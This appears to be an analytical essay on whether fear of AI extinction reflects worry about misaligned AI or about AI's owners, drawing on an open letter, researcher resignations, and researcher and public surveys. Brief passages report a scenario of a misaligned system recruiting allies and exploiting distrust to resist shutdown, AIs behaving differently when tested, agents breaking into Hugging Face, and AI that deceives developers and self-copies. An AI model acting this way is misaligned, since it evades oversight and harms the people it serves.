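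Because of this ambiguity, a signature can be weak evidence of what the signer fears. Suppose an employee is equally likely to fear mainly misaligned AI or mainly its owners. If 90% of people who mainly fear misaligned AI would sign a vague letter, and 80% of people who mainly fear its owners would, then a signature raises the probability that this employee mainly fears misaligned AI from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Suppose another letter stated that superintelligence would be just as dangerous if a trusted public laboratory built it. Perhaps 60% of people who mainly fear misaligned AI would sign it, but only 5% of people who mainly fear its owners. A signature would then raise that probability from 50% to 92% (0.6 ÷ 0.65). The second letter would be much better evidence of motive, but fewer people would sign it.

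### The comments on *Pacing the Frontier*

Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* gave their reasons in public comments. A copy of the signature list made on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names or anonymous entries and 70 comments.

About 20 of the comments mention a race or competition. Roughly a dozen mention misalignment or loss of control, and about half as many mention misuse, usually cyberattacks or weapons. Only three refer explicitly to the concentration of power, and two of those warn that badly designed limits on AI would cause it. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, for example, wrote that many proposals for a pause would put AI in a few hands. Many comments name no danger, including one that reads, in full, "Seat belts and speed limits save lives".

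People with very different views signed the same text. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans when nobody knows how to keep them under control. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Toby Scales of Google did not want the demands of capital markets alone to shape AI, a view similar to Ted Chiang's. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

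These comments are better evidence than the signatures, and they suggest that AI company employees worry more about racing and losing control than about who will end up with the power. But only 6% of the signers left a comment, and the signers were about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to an estimate that Mowshowitz quotes. Employees might also hesitate to write under their own names that they don't trust their employer with so much power. The five anonymous comments don't express that fear either, but five is too few to settle the matter.

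### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His stated reasons for leaving went much further than the letter. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him saying that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

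Coxon holds the mixed position, describing AI itself as the danger but also blaming competition. Fortune (2026) includes a passage asking researchers whether they want to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win. The Next Web notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to that pressure, but not fake.

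He seems to have been much less worried about the wrong people controlling AI. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Someone who mainly feared the wrong people gaining control would be more likely to see China as a reason to hurry.

Coxon also gave some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction is marketing. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers try to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. He had given up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public, so he did not stand to profit from exaggerating its technology's capabilities.

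This is one former employee's account of private conversations, but a colleague who stayed supported part of it. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his stated reason for worry is an unsolved technical problem.

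### Paul Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, Semafor reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

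*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's description of a misaligned AI system that works against a company or a government by recruiting human allies and playing people off against each other. If the government tried to shut the system down, he said, a person on the street would not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether officials or technology companies were abusing AI. In this scenario, a misaligned system can exploit distrust of the people in charge. Christiano also said that AI systems already change their behaviour when they think somebody is testing them.

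Christiano does care who has the technology. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which he argued that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China might otherwise steal a superintelligence. But he worried about theft partly because the laboratories could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

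Christiano wants this pause from AI laboratories in general, although he sits on the board of the foundation behind one of them. If misaligned goals motivate people's concern, we would expect them to want limits on every developer, including those they trust. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Ending the race would give researchers more time to find a better approach, but it would not remove the danger he describes.

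## What AI researchers say worries them

Jacob Coxon and Paul Christiano both worked on advanced AI for years and are far more worried than most of their colleagues. Surveys cover many more AI researchers but give very different impressions of how much they fear extinction. In October 2023, 51% of the researchers who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When another survey asked researchers in the summer of 2024 what worried them most about AI, only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

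Opinions probably did not change this much in nine months. The first survey asked for a probability, and the second asked what worried people most. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about losing their job.

### The greatest worry

The 2024 survey came from University College London (UCL). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wanted to find out whether the public debate represents what AI researchers think (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and 7.6% responded. The final sample had 4,260 researchers, 77% of them at universities or other research organisations.

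One of the questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended. This has a big advantage over a list of options because it doesn't put ideas such as extinction or corporate greed into respondents' heads, but someone then has to decide what thousands of short answers mean. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading them as the survey's main coder. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it did not help much, so they sorted the 3,718 usable answers by hand, giving each one up to three of 51 labels, or codes.

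No single worry dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). More people worried about hype (5.1%) than about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and policy, and conclude that researchers mostly think of AI as a "normal" technology.

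The survey shows that existential risk was not the main worry of most AI researchers in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It doesn't show how many considered extinction a serious possibility, because the open-ended question allowed only one worry. Only 2.1% of the answers to that question criticised technology companies, but when O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly whether the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, a majority agreed. Most of those who agreed had therefore written about something else. Some researchers who wrote about deepfakes may similarly have feared extinction without mentioning it.

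Researchers' worries also varied with what they expect AI to become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), while those who did not were much more likely to worry about hype (10% versus 2%). This pattern fits both explanations of concern about existential risk, because a person who doubts that anyone will build very capable AI has less reason to fear either its goals or a dictator with an army of robots.

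Karanam adds that about the same share of researchers in universities and in industry were most worried about existential risk. If talk of extinction were mainly marketing, one might expect company researchers to repeat it more often. This is only weak evidence against the marketing claim, because that claim is about executives and investors, and many of the company researchers in the sample probably had nothing to do with selling AI.

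### Adding up each side

The UCL codes let readers compare concern about misalignment with concern about control in the respondents' own words. The clearest codes for misalignment are existential risk (3.4%) and "alignment and control" (4.0%), totaling 7.4%. The clearest for control are power concentration (3.9%), development for profit (3.2%) and technology companies (2.1%), totaling 9.2%. Neither total includes malicious use, which has a higher percentage than either.

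The control side is slightly ahead, but the totals count some people more than once because one answer can have several codes. The percentages for the 50 codes in the published table add up to about 137%. A researcher who complained that a few technology giants develop AI only for profit, for example, could have received all three control codes. The four codes about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues say that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them.

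The overlap for the other codes is not reported, so we can only work out limits. The misalignment side would be 4.0% of answers if every answer with the existential risk code also had the alignment code, and 7.4% if no answer had both. By the same reasoning, the control side is between 3.9% and 9.2%, so either side could be ahead.

The result changes even more with the choice of codes. Several others arguably belong to one side or the other:

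| Codes counted | Misalignment side | Control side |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clearest codes | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Add advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) to the misalignment side | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Instead add inequality (3.8%) to the control side | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Instead add malicious use (10.6%) to the control side | 7.4% | 19.8% |
| Add all of these codes | 12.0% | 23.6% |

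The total for control concerns is much larger than the total for misaligned goals when malicious use is included, but the two are close when it is not. There is a good case for including it, because deliberate harm is part of the concern about control. But a researcher who fears that criminals will use AI to write computer viruses may have no objection to the companies that make it. The totals without malicious use are therefore better for judging whether researchers fear AI's owners, while the totals that include it are better for judging whether they fear people more than machines.

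O'Donovan and colleagues' "misuse" code is harder to classify. They define it as incorrect or inappropriate use, which could be an honest mistake, but their example is a respondent who fears what could happen "in the wrong hands". Karanam found that few people who wrote about misuse explained what they had in mind, and that it was often unclear whether they meant deliberate harm. Counting every answer coded as misuse would bring the control side to 33.5%, but it is not known how many of them belong there.

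Even some of the clearest codes are somewhat ambiguous. The existential risk code covers fears that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm". Its example is about rogue AI, but a permanent dictatorship would also fit that description. The example for the alignment and control code is a worry about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests, which may have nothing to do with extinction.

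At least one respondent explicitly chose between the two explanations, saying they worried about how criminals, armies and "profit-hungry corporations" use AI, and not about a superintelligence going rogue, as in the *Terminator* films. The table lists this answer under malicious use, although it is also about armies and companies. The respondent very clearly expressed concern about who controls AI and how it is used, but did not mention extinction.

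### Estimates of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the 2023 survey, which is now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey team offered each participant $50 and told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 15% of the people contacted took part.

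Each participant answered one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

| Question | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that future AI advances will cause this? | 47% |
| How likely is it that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause this? | 51% |
| How likely is it that future AI advances will cause this within the next 100 years? | 41% |

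The median answer was 10% for the question about inability to control AI and 5% for the other two. Extinction was therefore more than a fringe concern among these researchers, although fewer than one in 25 people in the UCL survey named it as their greatest worry.

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended the questions, saying it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't really answer the complaint, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction from "future AI advances" could be thinking of a misaligned superintelligence, a virus that terrorists made with AI's help, or a nuclear war between countries racing to build AI.

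The complaint does not apply to the second question, which was only about human inability to control AI. The estimates were just as high for that question, which at first sight is excellent evidence for the misalignment explanation. If taken literally, the answers would mean that loss of control accounts for all of the risk.

But the two estimates can't both be right, because extinction from loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the small difference. The wording may also have had an effect, because naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people often judge easily imagined events to be more likely. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million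 depending on how researchers asked.

Respondents were not asked a matching question about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by the people who own AI. If the median answer had also been 10%, the apparent evidence that misalignment worries researchers more would disappear, whereas a median of 1% would make that evidence strong.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object that the survey treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues agree that their participants are not expert forecasters, but they checked whether the survey had attracted people with a special interest in the subject and found that only about 10% had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans.

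The estimates also don't show whether researchers were worried. Many considered extinction possible, but a researcher might give it a 10% chance, expect it to be a century away and hardly ever think about it.

### Concern about particular scenarios

The AI Impacts survey also asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The largest share, 86%, said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. It was 71% for worse economic inequality.

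Two scenarios described AI with the wrong goals. In one, somebody sets a powerful system's goals incorrectly and it causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using weapons. In the other, AI with the wrong goals gains a lot of power, and people make fewer of the decisions. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by concern, these two came seventh and tenth, while authoritarian control came third.

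The same survey appears to support both explanations. The researchers gave high estimates for the chance of extinction from loss of control, but thought that dictators with AI deserved more concern than AI with the wrong goals. One reason may be that some scenarios are more likely than others. Governments already use AI to watch their citizens, and a researcher can be extremely concerned about that without expecting any government to stay in power permanently. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell whether participants rated a scenario as very concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

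The ratings are better evidence about worry over AI in general. They are also consistent with the UCL answers, even though one survey gave people a list and the other had them write their own answers. In both surveys, concerns about what people do with AI ranked above concerns about what AI might do by itself.

Other answers show that the researchers took misaligned goals seriously but doubted one step in the argument. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's warning that with highly capable systems, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A small majority called this a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%). But participants thought that taking actions to gain power was the least likely of 11 traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have by 2043. It was the only trait that the median participant gave less than an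 even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems seeking power, so many of these researchers accepted its beginning without being convinced of the rest. They could still give extinction a 5% or 10% chance, since people can take an outcome seriously without thinking it more likely than not.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to find the beliefs behind these disagreements. "P(doom)" is a nickname for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academic researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from interviews with AI researchers about the arguments for existential risk.

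The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

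The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents did not fit either one. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

People disagreed particularly sharply about the statement on turning AI off. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers gave it an average of 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. If you can always turn a system off, its goals do not matter very much, so disagreement about whether this is possible could explain much of the disagreement about misaligned AI.

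None of the nine statements was about who owns AI or what they might do with it, so Field could not have found a cluster of people who fear AI's owners. The "tool" cluster is still informative, because a dictator would want a tool with no goals of its own. If fear of AI's owners were the main reason researchers expected a catastrophe, people who saw AI as an obedient tool might be just as worried as everyone else, but they tended to think the risks were overstated. This fits Nielsen's observation that people who find rogue AI implausible often dismiss existential risk altogether.

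That is some evidence for the misalignment explanation. But the survey contained many statements about AI with its own drives, so respondents may have taken "catastrophic risks from advanced AI" to mean rogue AI. Someone who read it that way could call the risks overstated and still worry a great deal about tyrants using AI.

Field also measured how well people knew the ideas behind concern about misaligned AI. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with these ideas. Field suggests that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts.

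This assumes that learning about the ideas makes people worry. It might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The safety researchers made up only 9% of the group, about ten people, but they were very familiar with the ideas and very worried, so they could account for part of the link between familiarity and worry. Most came from the Cambridge research fellowship that Field was affiliated with.

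The AI Impacts survey found a similar pattern in a much larger group. Participants who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them only a little. Grace and colleagues also warn that worry may lead people to think more about the subject. To tell which causes which, researchers would have to explain the ideas to a randomly chosen group and see whether its members became more worried.

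If familiarity does cause worry, the argument about misaligned goals is part of why well-informed researchers are worried. But Field did not test how familiar people were with arguments about coups or gradual disempowerment, and reading about those might worry them just as much.

### The odds of a smaller catastrophe

The most recent of the four surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a list of 24 risks that included both explanations. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

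The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. They did this once for a world in which governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once for a world in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These are the estimates for the five risks that matter most here:

| Risk | If nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts | Which concern it fits |
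|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Both |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Control (misuse) |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | Control |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Misalignment |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Both |

The estimates for power centralization and misalignment in the first column are almost equal. The difference is too small to be meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralization alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The two estimates also come from partly different people, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. At the start, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 80 in power centralization.

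The experts expected that pragmatic efforts would reduce the risk from misalignment by nearly half and the risk from power centralization by somewhat less. One of them called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague. An expert who imagined better safety testing would expect it to help with misalignment and do little about power centralization, while one who imagined breaking up the largest companies might expect the opposite.

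Competitive dynamics, the risk that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, fell by the largest proportion. That is encouraging for people who hold the mixed position, but the experts did not say how much of the danger from misalignment would remain if the race ended.

All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they knew much about them. The five most common choices, which did not include misalignment, were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If the experts had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

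The list's overlapping categories may have reduced the number of experts who chose misalignment. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, hacking, designing weapons and spreading copies of itself. The definition includes harm from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. An expert who feared an AI that deceives its developers and copies itself onto other computers could have chosen either this category or misalignment. So some of the 21.6% who chose dangerous capabilities probably feared misaligned AI, but others will have been thinking of terrorists.

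Power centralization is also a mixed category. Its full name includes the "unfair distribution of benefits", so it would suit both an expert who fears permanent rule by one company and one who thinks AI will make rich countries richer. The misalignment category uses the MIT AI Risk Repository's broad definition, so it also covers more than unintended goals.

In their comments, the experts gave very different views of the same list. One chose misalignment "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons". Another expected serious harm because companies would trust AI blindly and depend on a few suppliers, and wrote that the problem was people using AI in the wrong ways, not AI being "bad" or "misaligned".

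### How small a catastrophe can be

The estimates in the Delphi study are far higher than most estimates of extinction because "catastrophic" covers much smaller events. An outcome counts if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. One expert pointed out that losses would reach $100 billion if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year.

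Saeri and colleagues say that their definition of a catastrophe was more lenient than those in forecasting tournaments. One tournament required 800 million deaths, and the corresponding estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. This suggests that outcomes close to extinction made up only a small part of the 18% for power centralization and the 17% for misalignment. A monopoly could easily cost people $100 billion without threatening the species, but a misaligned system powerful enough to do that much damage might be harder to stop. The experts could therefore give the two risks similar odds of a catastrophe and very different odds of an existential one.

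The top category on the scale includes "existential threat to humanity" and "authoritarian lock-in", so some experts may have had an existential catastrophe in mind. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the examples in this category are not equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. But each expert gave only one probability for the whole category, so we can't separate the probability they gave to a permanent dictatorship from the probability they gave to a single year of very high financial costs.

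The panel was also not typical of AI researchers. Nearly all its members had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and Saeri and colleagues say people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than other experts. But this makes it more striking that misalignment did not stand out as it had in the 2020 survey of existential risk specialists.

### What the surveys leave open

The three surveys that asked about both sides agree fairly well that, when it comes to AI in general, researchers worry more about harmful uses than about AI with the wrong goals. This was true whether researchers wrote their own answer, rated a list of scenarios or picked three risks out of 24. One team's wording is unlikely to explain the result, because the surveys had different organisers with different interests. The evidence that researchers mainly fear AI's owners, rather than criminals or propagandists,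 is weaker. Power centralization ranked high in the Delphi study, but only 3.9% of the UCL answers mentioned it.

Researchers' main worries don't show whether they also worry about extinction. A researcher could be sure that deepfakes will damage elections and also see a 10% chance that a misaligned superintelligence will wipe out humanity. She might tell UCL that she worries most about deepfakes. She might give AI Impacts a 10% estimate for extinction and say that false information deserves extreme concern. In the Delphi study, she might choose disinformation, weapons and dangerous capabilities.

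Her colleague agrees with her about deepfakes, but his 10% is the chance that a small group will use obedient AI to take permanent power over everyone else. He could give the same answers as her, except to the AI Impacts question about human inability to control AI. Even there he might say 10%, if he took "human inability" to mean that most people would have no control. Their survey answers could easily look the same even though they have opposite views of what makes AI an existential risk.

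A better survey would ask each person for the probability of existential catastrophe and then have them divide it among several causes, including misaligned AI and people who use obedient AI to take power. UCL could also reread the roughly 126 answers already coded as existential risk, set aside those that name no cause, and count how many cite AI's goals and how many cite its owners. The numbers would be small, but they would come from researchers who put existential risk first without being prompted.

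## What the American public said in 2026

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked American adults which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity. None of the four surveys of AI researchers made respondents choose between fearing AI itself and fearing the people who use it.

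The poll came out on 30 September, after several prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. It also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat), and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The three figures do not show that Americans fear for human survival because they distrust AI's owners, since the 52% is not really about owners and the three majorities may consist of rather different people.

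### Misuse rather than ownership

The phrase "to do harm to humanity" suggests intentional harm, so the 52% mainly measures concern about misuse. Respondents could have been thinking of terrorists, hackers, a foreign army, their own government or an executive who wants to rule the world. But it would be odd to describe a company that replaces its drivers with software as using AI to harm humanity, so the question hardly covers deployment for profit. If Quinnipiac had divided "humans" into criminals, governments and companies, we would know much more about whether Americans fear AI's owners.

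The mixed position doesn't fit either answer well. Suppose a woman expects that an AI company, to beat a rival, will release agents it can't control. She could choose the agents, which would do the harm, or the humans, who would let them do it.

A forced-choice question also doesn't show how many people have both worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose that as the greater worry, so some of those who chose humans presumably have it too. Both worries also came up when YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask people what they wanted AI companies to know. The 13 themes in their answers included corporate responsibility and preventing misuse, and people wanted AI to stay firmly under human control. However, the participants had volunteered to chat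 with an AI and were not representative of the country.

### The people who worry about survival

The answers of the 73% who were concerned about survival are better evidence of what motivates concern about existential risk than the answers of the whole public. The published totals imply that at most 45% of this group chose AI agents, since only 33% of the public did.

| Group | More concerned about humans using AI | More concerned about AI agents |
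|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 33% |
| Concerned about human survival (73% of adults) | Between 34% and 71% | Between 8% and 45% |
| Very concerned about human survival (38% of adults) | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | Between 0% and 87% |

Fewer than half of the Americans who were concerned about human survival said they were more worried about AI agents than about people. This is the best evidence in the poll against the misalignment explanation, at least for the general public. It is not conclusive, because "harm to humanity" includes much smaller harms than extinction. Someone could expect people to do most of the everyday damage with AI and still think only a rogue system could kill everyone.

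The totals give almost no information about the people who were very concerned. The share of them who chose AI agents could be anywhere from zero to nearly nine in ten. If those who worry most about survival have different reasons from those who worry a little, the overall result could be badly misleading.

The figures on trust have the same problem. Only 24% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 27% were either unconcerned about survival or gave no opinion. Those who trusted the leaders could all be among that 27%, which would mean a very strong link between distrust and fear, or they could be as worried as everyone else, which would mean no link. Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions, so comparing each person's answers would show which is closer to the truth.

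### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

Changes over time offer another way to test whether distrust of companies causes fear of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

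Concern about misalignment alone does not easily explain this. AI became far more capable in those three years, and liberals and conservatives could read about the same systems. If people were reacting only to what AI might do by itself, both groups should have become more worried.

Concern about who controls AI seems a more promising explanation, since liberals tend to be more suspicious of big companies. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were encouraging people to use AI to give the companies more power. Seventy-eight percent said yes, including 86% of liberals, 77% of moderates and 75% of conservatives.

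But a difference of 11 points in distrust is too small to account for a difference of 17 points in fear. Even if everyone who thinks AI companies want more power feared the end of humanity, and nobody else did, the gap between liberals and conservatives would be only 11 points. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys, and sampling error alone could change the 11 points by five or six. A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Liberals might distrust the companies much more intensely, even though most conservatives distrust them too.

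Distrust of AI companies doesn't seem to be enough to make people fear extinction, either. Three-quarters of conservatives in one survey thought AI companies wanted more power, but only 44% in another were concerned about AI ending humanity. If both surveys are accurate, at least 31% of conservatives distrust the companies' motives but don't share that concern.

There is also little sign that the public as a whole distrusts companies more than it did in 2023. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen slightly over the past year but was still somewhat higher than in 2023. That result covers all Americans, so liberals could have lost trust while others gained it.

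### Other explanations for the gap

Liberals may fear AI more than conservatives do because they distrust the government, rather than because they distrust AI companies. CBS News also asked whether US government policy would make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways. Eighty-five percent of liberals said it probably or certainly would not, compared with 51% of conservatives. That 34-point gap is three times the gap in distrust of AI companies, and large enough to account for the difference in fear.

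The timing also fits, since the president in 2023 was a Democrat and since January 2025 has been Donald Trump, who has resisted calls to slow AI development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapprove of how he is handling AI. Which explanation this supports depends on what liberals expect his government to do. Those who think it will use AI to watch or punish its opponents have a control concern, while those who think it will let companies build systems that nobody can control have a misalignment concern or hold the mixed position.

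Party loyalty could also affect people's opinions of AI even if they don't think about what the government will do. People often adopt the opinions of politicians they like and reject those of politicians they dislike. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 these figures had nearly reversed, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while confidence among all Americans had barely changed. Changes in the technology itself are unlikely to explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

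Party loyalty might even hide a change that affected everyone. Suppose progress in AI made both liberals and conservatives 9 points more likely to fear the end of humanity, while partisanship added 10 points among liberals and subtracted 10 among conservatives. Liberals would go from 42% to 61% and conservatives from 45% to 44%, matching YouGov's figures. The 9- and 10-point effects are invented, but they show that conservatives could have responded to progress in AI even though their answers barely changed.

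Another possibility is that liberals have come to dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, and are therefore readier to agree with anything bad about it. In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 75% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and 70% and 44% about its effect on economic inequality. When the same survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, the gap was only nine points (46% to 37%). The gap was wider for AI in September, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious. But "risks" could mean almost anything, so these answers may mostly reflect concerns about jobs and data centres.

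A change of president would help to separate these explanations. If a Democrat took office and liberals quickly became less afraid of AI while conservatives became more afraid, their fear would have depended heavily on who was in power. If the figure for liberals stayed at around 61%, distrust of the companies or fear of the technology would be a more plausible explanation.

### Sixteen concerns that rise and fall together

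Most polls ask about only a few dangers. Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, describes a study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, that asked 403 people in the United States about 16 concerns in October 2025. They rated each one from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Several of the concerns bear on the two explanations:

| Concern | Rank out of 16 | Which concern it fits |
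|---|---|---|
| Scams and manipulation of individuals | 2 | Control (misuse) |
| AI used for authoritarian control | 3 | Control |
| Concentration of power | 5 | Control |
| Ceding more and more control to AI | 7 | Neither clearly (closest to gradual disempowerment) |
| Inequality | 11 | Control |
| Superintelligence | 13 | Mostly misalignment |

Misinformation ranked first. The top three concerns were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, so people did seem to worry more about authoritarian governments with AI than about superintelligence. The order in the middle is less certain because many of the averages were close together. On average, people were still at least "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence and every other item except the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer.

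The superintelligence item covered both misaligned goals and who controls AI. About half of the participants read only a short definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence included the possibility that a person who controlled it might be able to control the entire world, followed by the question of whether anyone could control it at all. It also described a system that seizes the planet's resources because its inventor told it to make as much money as possible. Someone could rate this concern highly because of the inventor, the goal or both. The average concern rating was only 0.14 points higher among participants who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

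Another result makes it harder to interpret the ranking as support for the control explanation. Travis M. used factor analysis, a method for checking whether a few underlying scores can account for people's answers to many questions. For example, pupils who do well in maths often do well in history and French too, so we could give each pupil one score for general ability and use it to predict all of their marks fairly well. That score would be a factor. Nobody measures it directly, and it only summarises how the marks go together.

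In the AI study, one factor accounted for about 50% of the variance in the answers, meaning that a single score for each person's general worry about AI could account for about half of the differences between people's ratings. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This is almost the same result, because if every pair of 16 concerns had a correlation of exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or about 51%, of the variance.

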